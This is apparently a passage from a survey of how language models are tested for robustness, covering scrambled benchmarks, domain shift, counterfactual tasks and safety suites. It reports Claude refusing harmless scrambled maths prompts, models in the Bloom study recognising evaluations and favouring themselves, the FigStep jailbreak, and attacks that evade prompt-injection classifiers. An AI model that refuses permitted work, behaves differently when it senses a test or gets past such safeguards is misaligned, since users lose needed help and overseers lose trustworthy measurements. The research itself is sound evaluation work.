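| Every second row written backwards | How many primes / ?01 woleb era |

Averaged over all the changes, GPT-5.4 lost 3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%. Open-weight models did much worse, with Nemotron-7B losing 53% and Qwen3-30B losing 47%. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, although it is one of the strongest models in the study.

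Golikov and colleagues attribute Claude's result to refusals. They report that it declined to process most prompts with rearranged characters, and they suspect that its safety filters wrongly flagged the scrambled text as an attempt to get around its rules. Refusals could easily produce a drop of this size. If Claude refused every problem under seven of the 13 changes and did as well as usual under the other six, its score would fall by about 54%. Refusals make a model less useful, but they are not evidence about its mathematical ability. The chart of results combines them with other failed answers, so it does not show how well Claude did on the problems it attempted.

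For the open-weight models, the likelier explanation is that they could not read the problem. Language models process text in chunks of several characters, and mixing up the letters breaks the familiar chunks apart. Qwen3 and a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored 0% when the letters of two problems alternated. A model has to restore the text and then solve the problem:

accuracy = share of problems restored × share of those solved

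Qwen3 scored 16% on the 2024 problems when every second row of text was written backwards. It may have restored the text of a fifth of the problems and solved 80% of those, or restored all of them and solved only 16%. Scoring the restored text separately would show which happened. The length limit can also lower scores, because an answer that reaches it counts as wrong. When the text was written around the edge of a rectangle, Nemotron-7B used an average of 27,000 of the roughly 32,000 tokens allowed and solved none of the problems.

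A second experiment used ordinary, unscrambled problems. The models had to solve several in a row, and only the last one was scored. All five open-weight models did worse on it than on a problem given alone, so scrambled text is not their only weakness.

The small drops in score for GPT-5.4 and Gemini do not rule out contamination. Once a model has unscrambled a problem, it can still use any answer it memorised for the original wording. The benchmark therefore tests whether a model can handle strange formatting, but does little to stop it from relying on memorised answers.

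### Consistency as a by-product of skill

Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, argue that separate tests of this kind may deserve less attention, because a model becomes consistent on a task as it masters it. They gave nine open-weight models 100 items from each of six datasets. Each item came in 24 versions, which combined two phrasings, two numbers of solved examples, three noise conditions (two kinds of meaningless noise, or none) and two settings for how random the model's output is. They counted a model as robust on an item only if it gave the same answer all 24 times.

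Accuracy accounted for 92.4% of the variation in robustness. On the IMDb film reviews, the models were right 95% to 97% of the time and robust on 81% to 94% of the items. On hard datasets such as GPQA, accuracy and robustness were both much lower.

Accuracy and consistency are necessarily connected, since a model that is always right is also always consistent. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues allow for this by calculating how often a model would be consistent by chance. If it is right with probability p each time, it is right all 24 times with probability p²⁴, which is about 48% for p = 0.97. The models were far more consistent than that. But the calculation assumes that every item is equally hard. A model that always solves 97 easy items and always gives the same wrong answer to each of three hard ones has an accuracy of 97% and a consistency of 100%. Models may therefore exceed the chance figure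 mainly because some items are harder than others.

A model can also be consistently wrong. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues checked their idea against ToRR, a benchmark of questions about tables that measures how much a model's score varies between versions of an item. In the financial part, Llama 3.1 8B got 4% of the answers right but had the highest robustness of all 14 models. Models with similarly high accuracy can differ in robustness too. Two of OpenAI's open models were within a point of each other in accuracy on BoolQ, but the larger was robust on 78% of the items and the smaller on 56%.

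Their results are compatible with those of Golikov and colleagues if unscrambling text is a separate task that some models have mastered and others have not. The researchers say their study covers only light changes that preserve the meaning, so it does not extend to changes like the irrelevant clauses in GSM-Symbolic, which lowered even o1-preview's score on school arithmetic by many points. Their advice that models are ready for use on older and easier tasks seems a little optimistic, because even on the film reviews, 6% to 19% of the items got a different answer in at least one version.

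### Suites for safety-relevant conduct

Developers also want to know whether a model still behaves acceptably when the wording or the situation changes. *SDEval* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) rewrites existing safety tests for models that handle both images and text. It replaces words, adds spelling mistakes, mixes languages, redraws pictures or moves text into the picture, and another model checks that the meaning hasn't changed.

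On VLSBench, one of the two safety tests, the share of safe responses fell from 58.5% to 52.8% for GPT-4o and from 38.2% to 29.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the other, MLLMGuard, the share of fully safe and responsible responses from InternVL-3-78B fell from 39.0% to 21.4%. The same changes lowered that model's score on MMVet, a general ability test, by only 2.7 points.

Wang and colleagues take the drops as a sign that models had memorised safe answers to the published tests. Their own breakdown for an older model, InternVL-Chat-V1.5, points to other causes. The largest drop, from 40.2% to 17.1%, came from FigStep, which puts the question into the picture as text. FigStep is a published technique for getting around a model's safety training, so it should work on new questions too. Adding an instruction to answer step by step lowered the share to 31.0%, even though the original question was unchanged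 and a memorised answer would still have fitted. SDEval is better evidence that safe behaviour is fragile than that the old tests had leaked.

Bloom, a tool from Anthropic, replaces the fixed list of questions with a description of the behaviour. Anthropic's announcement presents it as a faster way to replace tests of conduct that have leaked or that newer models have outgrown. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, describe four stages:

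1. A model reads the description of a behaviour, with any example conversations, and works out what to look for.
2. It invents situations that might bring the behaviour out.
3. It acts out each situation with the model under test, playing the user and simulating any software tools.
4. A judge model scores each conversation from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appears.

The main result is the share of conversations that score 7 or more. Gupta and colleagues measured four behaviours in 16 models, with three sets of 100 conversations each. The behaviours included encouraging a user's delusions and favouring the model itself when asked to be a neutral judge.

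Nobody knows the true rate of such behaviours, so Bloom's developers checked its accuracy indirectly in two ways. First, they instructed models to show ten odd habits, and Bloom distinguished nine of the altered models from the normal version. The tenth habit was self-promotion, which the normal model showed about as often. Second, they scored 40 conversations by hand, and the best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, had a rank correlation of 0.86 with their scores. That figure is probably a little high, because they had refined the judge's instructions partly by looking at that model's mistakes.

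The rates depend on which models run the test. In one of the altered models, the instructed habit raised the average score by about 6 points with most questioners (the models playing the user), but by only 1 point with GPT-5. A low rate may therefore mean that the questioner was bad at bringing the behaviour out. Comparisons between models are more reliable if every model faces the same questioner, but the ranking for self-favouring still changed considerably with how much reasoning the questioner did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked as the least biased under nearly all settings.

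### What a pass can show

Gardner and colleagues write that contrast sets "only have negative predictive power", meaning that they can reveal a fault but cannot confirm that there is none. The same applies to every suite in this section. For example, the three commercial services all passed Ribeiro and colleagues' simple fairness tests, which used sentences like "I am a black woman", but the researchers concluded only that the services were not unfair enough to fail these tests.

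A pass puts an upper limit on the failure rate for cases like those tested. If a model behaves well in all 300 of its conversations with Bloom, the true failure rate in such conversations is probably below about 1%. For a chatbot that has ten million similar conversations a week, that could still mean up to 100,000 failures a week. The rate in everyday use should be lower, because Bloom looks for situations that provoke the behaviour. The limit doesn't cover behaviours missing from the list, and Microsoft's team found new ones in an afternoon even after testing its product for years.

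Another problem is that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. In Gupta and colleagues' study, four of the 16 models repeatedly remarked that they seemed to be in an evaluation: Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4. Sonnet 4.5 also looked the least biased, but its rate of self-favouring rose slightly when the researchers removed its conversations with strong signs of such awareness, along with unrealistic or invalid ones.

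The small size of that change is somewhat reassuring, but the filter misses any conversation in which a model recognised the test without saying so. Those conversations stayed in the results and counted as ordinary good behaviour.

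## Measuring the drop from one domain to another

A model trained to tell praise from complaint in reviews of kitchen equipment may do badly at the same task on tweets. To measure such a drop, testers train a model on data from one source, or domain, and compare its scores on new items from that domain and on items from another, keeping the task the same. Ideally only the inputs change (a covariate shift), but in practice the people who labelled the two sets rarely followed exactly the same rules.

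Behavioural test suites mostly use sentences written to expose a particular fault. Tests of domain shift can use reviews, medical images or program code that people produced for other reasons, so the results are closer to how a model performs when used in a new setting.

### WILDS and BOSS

Much of the method dates from around 2020, when researchers usually trained a separate model for each task and knew exactly what was in its task-specific training data. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) assembled ten datasets with shifts that occur in real use. The table shows the percentage scores of ordinary models on five of them.

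| Dataset and task | What changes | Familiar | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17, finding tumours in tissue images | Hospital | 93.2 | 70.3 |
| GlobalWheat, finding ears of wheat in photos | Country | 63.3 | 49.6 |
| CivilComments, spotting toxic comments | Group of people mentioned | 92.2 | 56.0 |
| Amazon, predicting a review's star rating | Reviewer | 71.9 | 53.8 |
| Py150, predicting the next name in a program | Software project | 75.4 | 67.9 |

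The drops are calculated in different ways. For CivilComments, the "shifted" score is the accuracy for the group on which the model does worst. For Amazon, it is the accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile. Some reviewers would have low accuracy by chance alone. If the model were right 71.9% of the time for everyone, and each reviewer had 50 reviews in the test, the 10th percentile would still be only about 64%. In that case, about 8 of the 18 points would come from chance rather than the change of reviewer.

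A model may also score lower on a new domain because the examples there are harder. Wheat grows more densely in some regions, which makes the ears harder to tell apart, so a model might do worse on photos from a new country even if it had trained on photos from there. Koh and colleagues therefore trained a second model on a mixture that included some photos from the new countries, and compared the two models on photos from those countries only. The 13.7-point drop for wheat comes from this comparison, so harder photos do not explain it. For the tumour images, they compared one model's scores on different hospitals, so harder images could explain part of that drop.

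WILDS also cannot show how common large drops are, because a large drop was a condition for including a dataset. Koh and colleagues left out shifts that made little difference, such as those between product categories in Amazon reviews and between users in Yelp reviews.

In *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) built BOSS, a suite of 20 datasets covering five language tasks. Each task has one large, varied training set and three test sets from other sources. They complained that earlier researchers had often picked test sets by popularity. For example, researchers commonly trained on one set of film reviews, IMDb, and tested on another, SST, although the two are very similar in content.

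A T5-large model trained on Amazon reviews from 29 product categories was used to choose the test sets for sentiment classification. The aim was to find datasets that differed in meaning from the Amazon reviews and on which the model did badly. The model scored 90.9% on Amazon, 75.2% on SST, 49.9% on tweets and 47.4% on DynaSent, which is partly adversarial. It scored 92.7% on IMDb, higher than on Amazon, probably in part because IMDb has no neutral reviews.

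Choosing test sets this way probably exaggerates the drops, as in adversarial data collection, especially for T5-large and related models. In the same study, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 85.6% on Amazon and 74.5% on DynaSent without any examples from either. Its drop is much smaller, but nobody outside OpenAI knows whether its training data included either dataset.

### Accuracy on the line

A model's score in a new domain often depends mostly on how good it is in the old one. Recht and colleagues had found that scores on their copies of ImageNet and CIFAR-10 closely followed scores on the originals. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) checked whether this also holds for larger shifts. They trained many different models on the same data, tested each one in and out of its domain, and plotted the two scores against each other, using more than 3,000 models in all.

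The points form a much straighter line on a stretched scale. Going from 98% to 99% halves a model's errors, while going from 50% to 51% hardly changes them, so the scale should place the first pair further apart. Miller and colleagues used the probit function, Φ⁻¹, which converts an accuracy into the point on a standard bell curve with that share of the area to its left. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2.

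On this scale, a straight line explained 99.6% of the variation among 219 models on the ImageNet copy and 98.4% among 162 models on satellite photos from later years. Old methods, such as looking up the most similar training image, fell on the same line as modern neural networks. Longer training or more data from the same domain moved a model along the line but not off it.

Miller and colleagues also give a simple case in which such a line must appear. Suppose the data forms two round clouds of points, one per label, and a model separates them with a flat boundary. In the new domain, the distance between the clouds is multiplied by α and their spread by γ, and the clouds also move a little in a random direction. With enough dimensions, the random movement hardly matters, and:

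Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(old accuracy)

If α is 0.7 and γ is 1, a model that scores 95% in the old domain scores about 87.5% in the new one, and a model that scores 80% drops to about 72%. This result holds only if the model has no information about which direction the clouds move. A model previously trained on other data may have that information, so it can do better than the line predicts.

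### Effective robustness

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, used the line to separate robustness from general ability. They call the distance above it effective robustness:

effective robustness = actual new accuracy − new accuracy predicted from the old accuracy

For the prediction, they fitted a line to 78 ordinary models. They used the logit function, ln(a / (1 − a)), which stretches the scale in nearly the same way as the probit. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) gives such a line for the average accuracy on several shifted versions of ImageNet, fitted to the same kind of ordinary models:

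logit(predicted new accuracy) = 0.76 · logit(old accuracy) − 1.49

Model A, an invented example, scores 80% on ImageNet. The logit of 0.8 is 1.386, so the formula gives 0.76 × 1.386 − 1.49 = −0.436, which converts back to an accuracy of 39.3%.

| | ImageNet | Shifted tests | Drop | Predicted | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 45% | 35 | 39.3% | +5.7 |
| Model B | 90% | 54% | 36 | 54.5% | −0.5 |

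The two models lose almost the same number of points, but on the shifted images A does clearly better than ordinary models with similar accuracy on the original test, while B does about as well as its original accuracy would predict. B is still the better choice for anyone who needs correct answers on the shifted images.

Effective robustness can rise even when a model's accuracy falls. Taori and colleagues found that models trained to withstand tiny, deliberate changes to an image were on average 6.7 points above the line on a test of consistency between neighbouring video frames. But for models of one standard design, such training lowered accuracy on the same test by an average of 8.5 points. Taori and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting the change in accuracy, which they call relative robustness.

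Across 204 models, most techniques for improving robustness gave no effective robustness on natural shifts, meaning they did not raise accuracy above what a model's score on the original test set would predict. Training on larger and more varied data sometimes helped, and the best examples gained 1 to 2 points on the ImageNet copy. But one model trained on 300 million images scored slightly below its predicted accuracy.

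The measure also needs a test that is in-distribution for every model in the comparison. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) compares models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, a collection of Flickr photos, and finds that the results depend on which dataset the in-distribution test comes from. The same problem arises with language models from different companies, which are trained on different data.

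### The line for language models

In *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) tested over 350 language models that answer questions about a text. The familiar domain was SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, and the 15 other datasets included questions about news, medical articles and Amazon reviews. When scores on the other datasets were plotted against scores on SQuAD, models fully trained on SQuAD fell close to one line, whatever their design or size.

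Models that answered without training on SQuAD, or with only a few examples in the prompt, were well above that line. The best fully trained model scored more than 10 points higher on SQuAD than the best model with examples in the prompt, but the two did about equally well on the other datasets. Training some GPT models on 1,024 examples instead of 16 also reduced their effective robustness.

This doesn't necessarily mean the untrained models generalise better. Training on SQuAD teaches a model how long the answers usually are and which phrases the question writers tended to pick, which helps only on SQuAD. A model without this training lacks that advantage on SQuAD, so its score would fall less on other tests, and that alone would put it above the line.

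A newer study found similar regularities without using accuracy. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, compared how well a model predicts general text with how well it predicts the correct answers to test questions. They measured prediction in bits per byte, and used over 6,000 saved versions of models. The two losses followed a smooth curve:

L_test ≈ K · (L_text − E_text)^κ + E_test

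L_text and L_test are the model's losses on general text and on the correct answers, and E_text and E_test are the lowest losses it could reach with that training data. K and κ are fitted to the data.

Changing the model's size or basic design made little difference to the curve, while changing the training text shifted it a lot. The models trained from scratch for the study had only about 420 million parameters, so much larger models could behave differently. But if the result holds, an unusually good score in a new domain may simply mean that the model's training data included relevant text. When the training data is secret, an outsider cannot tell whether that or a better ability to generalise explains the score.

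### Exceptions to the line

The tumour images in WILDS are a clear exception. Models with 95% accuracy on images from hospitals in their training data scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% on images from a new hospital. Adding random noise to CIFAR-10 images also broke the pattern, and a straight line explained only 44% of the variation. When Miller and colleagues gave the noise the same statistical structure as the images, this rose to 93%, an increase their theory predicts.

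In BOSS, Yuan and colleagues compared models' scores in the original domain with their scores in new domains. For most pairs of datasets, the relationship was linear. For questions about a text, as scores in the original domain improved, scores in the new domains rose slowly at first and then much faster. Yuan and colleagues suggest that this happens because models learn shortcuts before they learn the task. For natural language inference (deciding whether a statement follows from a text), the curve was V-shaped, with scores in the new domain falling before they rose.

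The way the new domain was built partly explains the main example of the V-shape. That domain was Adversarial NLI, where scores ranged only from about 28% to 38% and guessing gives 33%. People had written many of its items to fool models trained on data that included MNLI, the familiar domain here, so a new model that learns the same patterns from MNLI can do worse than guessing. In one other case, the relation was negative throughout. The better a model was at spotting toxic comments, the worse it did on comments that a program had altered to fool such models.

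Misleading clues can also bend or reverse the line without adversarial items. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) reports a moon-shaped curve when a clue is linked to the right answer in one group of data but not in another. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) combined such a clue with wrong labels. In one experiment, the colour of a handwritten digit was a clue to its label during training, and some of the labels were wrong. When many were wrong, models that did better in the training domain did worse outside it. In a similar experiment with satellite photos, stopping training before the models memorised the wrong labels restored the usual positive relation.

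*Deconstructing Distributions* (2022) describes a set of 1,000 ordinary, correctly labelled pictures, similar to those in CIFAR-10, on which models with higher CIFAR-10 scores tend to do worse. This proves that scores on two test sets need not rise together along a line, but the pictures were chosen for this property, so such sets may be rare in practice.

### Does success in one new domain predict success in another?

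Researchers often draw a general conclusion from a single out-of-distribution test. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, examined whether that is justified. They trained seven models from the OPT and OLMo2 families, with 2.7 to 32 billion parameters, on natural language inference. Each model was trained on up to 128 examples from either SNLI or MNLI and tested on seven other datasets. These are the results for the largest model in each family after training on 128 SNLI examples, in percent and averaged over three runs. Guessing gives 50%.

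| Test | OPT 30B | OLMo2 32B |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI (training domain) | 96.1 | 98.0 |
| MNLI | 86.0 | 84.1 |
| SciTail | 76.8 | 60.7 |
| RTE | 70.7 | 70.9 |
| HANS | 58.8 | 66.7 |
| ANLI (Adversarial NLI) | 53.0 | 65.4 |
| WNLI | 52.0 | 73.9 |
| PAWS | 49.7 | 69.6 |

OPT 30B would seem to generalise well if tested only on MNLI, and not at all if tested only on PAWS. The better model also varies by dataset, with OPT ahead of OLMo2 by 16 points on SciTail, which uses school science questions, and behind it by 20 on PAWS.

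PAWS consists of sentence pairs that share nearly all their words, such as "The train from Bonn to Cologne was late" and "The train from Cologne to Bonn was late". A model that relies on shared words will fail on it, and OPT's low score on HANS also suggests that OPT relies on them. However, PAWS was originally a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, which differs slightly from whether one follows from the other, so some of the failure may come from the change in task.

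Boglioni and colleagues then looked at how scores on different tests move together during training. Most scores rise as a model learns the task, so any two tests will usually appear related. To remove this common cause, they calculated a partial correlation. At each saved version, or checkpoint, t, they recorded the score in the training domain, s(t), and the score on each other test d, s_d(t). They fitted a curve f_d that predicts the second score from the first, and kept what was left over:

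e_d(t) = s_d(t) − f_d(s(t))

The partial correlation of two tests is the ordinary correlation of their leftovers:

ρ(d₁, d₂) = corr(e_d₁, e_d₂)

Here is an invented example with four checkpoints and a straight line for f_d:

| Checkpoint | Training domain | Test A: predicted, actual | Leftover A | Test B: predicted, actual | Leftover B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 60, 60 | 0 | 50, 51 | +1 |
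| 2 | 75 | 64, 65 | +1 | 55, 53 | −2 |
| 3 | 80 | 68, 66 | −2 | 60, 61 | +1 |
| 4 | 85 | 72, 73 | +1 | 65, 65 | 0 |

The actual scores on tests A and B have a correlation of 0.90 because both rise during training. The differences between actual and expected scores have a correlation of −0.67, so when the model did better than expected on one test, it tended to do worse than expected on the other.

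Boglioni and colleagues found no stable pattern in the real results. Two tests could have a strong positive partial correlation for one model and a negative one for another. The correlations did not grow stronger with model size, and neither training set gave clearly stronger correlations than the other. They conclude that researchers need several out-of-distribution tests before making claims about generalisation.

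This is compatible with the work of Miller and colleagues, who studied how out-of-domain scores depend on in-domain scores. Boglioni and colleagues removed that relation and examined the residuals, which may be very noisy. For example, the smallest OPT model, trained on MNLI, scored between 46% and 52% on four of the seven tests. Its residuals on those tests are probably mostly chance variation, which has little reason to match from one test to another. Neighbouring checkpoints also resemble each other, so two unrelated scores that drift slowly can appear strongly correlated. The very different scores in the first table are therefore better evidence against relying on one test than the lack of a pattern in the partial correlations.

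The study covers only natural language inference, and both model families are now old. Training on 128 examples also did not always work well. After training on MNLI, OLMo2 13B scored 61.2% on MNLI, compared with 75.1% for the 7-billion-parameter version. Boglioni and colleagues couldn't establish whether the models had seen the test sets in their original training. Their checks found no sign of outright memorisation but were mostly inconclusive.

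### Finding data that a web-scale model has not seen

All of these studies call a dataset out-of-distribution because it differs from the task-specific training set, but the models' earlier training on web text may have covered it. Yuan and colleagues concede that it is unclear which of their datasets are out-of-distribution for a large language model, and they consider only a shift in time confirmed. Image models have the same problem. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) suggests that the usual tests of domain shift have become too easy for CLIP, a model trained on images and text from the web, possibly because of contamination.

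The most direct solution is to search the training data, if the developer has published it. Boglioni and colleagues considered this for OLMo2 but found it harder than expected, because most tools need an enormous index of all the data. Spiesberger and colleagues managed it for part of Olmo 3's data by comparing the meanings of texts. Even a complete search mainly finds copies of particular items. To show that a whole domain is missing, a researcher must also decide how similar a text has to be to count as part of that domain. For example, the training data may contain many medical textbooks but no medical questions.

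A researcher can avoid the search by training a model on data with a known gap. In *Facts in Stats*, Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025) used a program to generate all the training data. Each "fact" was a pair of symbols, and each of ten templates was a rule for producing the filler symbols around it. A fact appeared in only some of the templates during training, so its combinations with the other templates were certain to be new.

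Every model learned to recall the facts in familiar templates. When each fact had appeared in only one or two templates, recall in new templates sometimes failed however long the model trained, depending on how the templates differed. When each fact had appeared in more templates, the models took longer to learn but could recall the facts in new ones. This is unusually clean evidence that variety in training can cause generalisation. But the models were tiny, with four layers and a vocabulary of about 200 symbols, and the results don't show which domains are new to GPT-6.2 Astra.

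In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) used a somewhat more natural gap between training and test data. They trained a small model only on short stories written by GPT-4, which should contain no typing errors. Text with typing errors was therefore new to the model, and they could control how far it departed from the training data by changing the share of misspelled words.

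They then tried the same change on large models, adding typing errors to the questions in MMLU. This is a synthetic shift, which is cheap and works on any model:

| Model | No errors | Errors in 5% of words |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.7% | 51.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 82.1% | 74.9% |
| GPT-5-thinking-nano | 91.3% | 86.5% |

The web is full of typing errors, so they are hardly outside these models' training data, even if they are rare in exam questions. Also, GPT-4o mini lost 7 points when 5% of the words had errors, but only another 6 when the share rose to 75%. If the errors were the main cause, the second drop should have been far larger. Something else may have differed between the clean and altered tests, such as the form of the prompt.

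Synthetic shifts may also be a poor guide to natural ones. Taori and colleagues found that resistance to artificial changes, such as blur and noise, predicted resistance to natural shifts weakly at best. They tested image models, but there is no obvious reason to expect a language model's performance on text with typing errors to predict how it will handle contracts or medical records. The best available test material for a large commercial model is probably text from after its training cutoff, in a field with little published text, though its novelty to the model remains an assumption.

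### Classifiers that detect malicious prompts

The question is easier to answer for a safety classifier, a program that flags dangerous input to a language model, if its makers know which datasets they trained it on. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026), who works for the security company Zenity, collected 18 datasets with 105,000 prompts. About half the prompts were malicious, such as requests for help with crimes or instructions hidden in an email to hijack an AI agent. Fomin trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of language models as they read each prompt.

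The usual test splits every dataset at random, so the classifier sees examples from all of them in training. Fomin compared this with holding out each dataset in turn and testing on it. The measure was AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen malicious prompt gets a higher danger score than a randomly chosen harmless one. With Llama 3.1 8B, AUC fell from 0.996 to 0.912, so the share of pairs in the wrong order rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Across four language models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

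Part of this drop may come from how the scores are combined. Each omitted dataset is scored by a different classifier, and two classifiers may use the scale differently, so combining their scores can put some pairs in the wrong order. Fomin also compared accuracy separately for six datasets, where this problem does not arise in the same way. The classifiers lost between 1 and 25 points when the dataset they were tested on was left out of their training. Both scores in each comparison come from the same source of test data, as Koh and colleagues recommend, so harder prompts are unlikely to explain the loss.

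The likely cause is a shortcut. Eleven of the datasets contain only malicious or only harmless prompts. Every email from the Enron collection is harmless, for example, so a classifier can learn that anything formatted like an Enron email is safe. A separate classifier correctly identified a prompt's dataset 96.6% of the time. But the drop was also large for datasets with both kinds of prompt, so the shortcut can't only be giving every prompt in a dataset the same label.

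To find the shortcuts, Fomin used a tool that splits a model's internal activity into separate features, and measured how well each feature's weight in the classifier survived the removal of a dataset:

retention = the lowest value, over all omitted datasets, of (weight without the dataset / weight with all datasets)

If a feature's weight falls from 0.8 in the full classifier to 0.1 when the Enron emails are removed, its retention is at most 0.125, which suggests that its usefulness depended on those emails. By this measure, between 28% and 44% of the most important features were shortcuts. Several standard remedies, such as giving some examples more weight in training, did not close the gap.

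No single setting worked best on every new dataset. On HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, the standard classifier was right only 43% of the time. Reading the model's activity at a slightly later point in the prompt raised accuracy to 65%, but lowered it from 71% to 29% on another dataset, LLMail. A developer who tested on only one of these datasets would have chosen the worse setting for the other.

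Leaving a dataset out of training simulates an accidental change in the input, whereas attackers look for prompts that a classifier will miss. Fomin cites a 2025 study in which Nasr and colleagues got past twelve recent defences by adapting their attacks to each one. A classifier that does well on a left-out dataset may therefore still fail against a deliberate attack.

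## Tasks whose rules the model has not met

Tests of domain shift keep the task the same, so a model can keep using the procedure it learned for that task. A tester can also change the task itself, the last of the five degrees of novelty. Recalled answers don't help with rules that a model has never met, and a recalled procedure may produce the wrong answer. The tester can explain the new rules or leave the model to work them out.

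### One changed rule

In base 10, 27 + 62 is 89. In base 9, which has only the digits 0 to 8, the answer is 100. The method is the same, except that each column carries at nine instead of ten. The right-hand column adds up to nine (7 + 2), so the solver writes 0 and carries 1. The next column also adds up to nine (2 + 6 + 1), so the solver does the same again. A model that has learned how to add should get both sums right, while one that has only memorised sums in base 10 will answer 89 to both.

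Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, built 11 pairs of tasks like this one and called the changed versions counterfactual tasks. They describe a task as a function:

y = f_w(x)

Here x is the input, y is the right answer, and w is the set of conditions the task assumes, such as the number base. Most new test items change x and keep w, whereas a counterfactual task changes w.

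A model might fail simply because it overlooked the new rule. Wu and colleagues therefore added a comprehension check, a much easier question that also depends on the rule. For base 9, they asked which number comes after a given one. The number after 18 is 20 in base 9, so a model that answers 19 is still counting in base 10. These are some of GPT-4's scores in percent, with an instruction to think step by step:

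| Task | Changed rule | Usual version | Changed version | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | Base 9 | 98.2 | 38.6 | 90.0 |
| Predicting a program's output | Lists count from 1, not 0 | 73.5 | 24.8 | 90.9 |
| Judging whether chess openings are legal | Knights and bishops swap places | 87.8 | 53.6 | 100 |
| Completing a set in the card game SET | One matching rule reversed | 100 | 61.0 | 96.0 |
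| Drawing logical conclusions | Premises contradict common sense | 98.8 | 82.7 | 97.4 |

Guessing gives 50% on the chess task, so GPT-4 had almost no ability left there. Misunderstanding the base explains little of the drop in addition accuracy. If GPT-4 had misunderstood which base to use in 10% of cases and otherwise added as well as in base 10, it would have scored about 88%.

The check does not rule out that the changed task is harder. Sums in base 9 have more digits on average, as Wu and colleagues point out. Comparing two unusual bases avoids most of this problem. Base 8 is about as hard as base 9 but much more common in computing, and GPT-4 scored 60.2% in base 8, 22 points more than in base 9. When it was not told to think step by step, the difference was 59 points. The most likely reason seems to be that GPT-4 had more practice with base 8.

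But GPT-4 could mostly carry out the right procedure once it had seen solved examples. After 16 of them, it scored 88.4% in base 9 and 99.9% in base 8, the latter matching its base 10 score. Wu and colleagues also found that models with higher scores on the usual tasks generally did better on the changed ones, and they conclude that reasoning and recitation can coexist.

In 2024, Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell tested people and GPT models on letter puzzles in a scrambled alphabet. People still did well, but the models did much worse than with the usual alphabet. Taylor Webb and colleagues replied that GPT-4 could solve such puzzles if it could run code, which suggests that its difficulty was partly in counting letter positions. These models are now out of date, and their scores are a poor guide to current ones.

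### Known parts in new combinations

An older approach keeps the rules the same but withholds some combinations of familiar parts from training. In SCAN, which Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni presented in 2018, a program has to turn commands such as "walk twice" into sequences of actions. One version of the training data included "walk twice" and "run twice" but used "jump" only on its own. The neural networks of the time correctly translated only about 1% of the commands that combined "jump" with other words.

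COGS, a 2020 test by Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen, requires a model to translate English sentences into logical formulas. A noun might appear only as a subject in training and only as an object in the test. Models scored 96% to 99% on familiar combinations and 16% to 35% on new ones.

These splits work only if the tester controls the training data. Training data from the web contains "jump twice" many times, and probably SCAN as well. In 2022, researchers at Google reported that a language model given just 14 examples of how to break a command into parts reached at least 99% accuracy on every split of SCAN.

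In 2023, MTOB tested models on Kalamang, a real language that has fewer than 200 speakers and hardly appears on the web. Garrett Tanzer and colleagues gave models a grammar book, a word list and example sentences, and asked for translations. On a 0 to 100 measure of character overlap with reference translations, the best model scored 44.7 when translating into English, and a person who had learned from the same material scored 51.6. Seth Aycock and colleagues later found that nearly all the benefit of the book came from its example sentences and hardly any from its grammar explanations. MTOB was therefore a good test of learning from examples, but not of following unfamiliar written rules.

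### Finding a rule from examples

François Chollet published the first ARC-AGI test in 2019. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rule might be that every shape falls to the bottom, or that the largest shape changes colour. Every task has its own rule, and the rules use only very basic ideas, such as objects and symmetry.

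Language models made almost no progress on ARC-AGI for years, going from 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% for GPT-4o in 2024 (Chollet, quoted in Willison, 2024). OpenAI's o3 then scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much compute, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). OpenAI had trained o3 on the public practice tasks, so the format was familiar, but the test tasks were not public.

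ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, released the harder ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. People need about five minutes for one of its tasks, compared with half a minute for one from the original test. Models have now nearly saturated both tests. In ARC Prize's results table, GPT-6.2 scores 98.5% on the original, as do several other models, and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2.

The foundation suspects that practice explains part of this. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), the technical report on the third test, describes a case in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think received the grids as plain numbers. In its reasoning, the model referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. ARC-AGI uses the same colour code, but the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the test. This is good evidence that the model's training data included ARC-AGI material, but it does not prove that the data included the private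 tasks.

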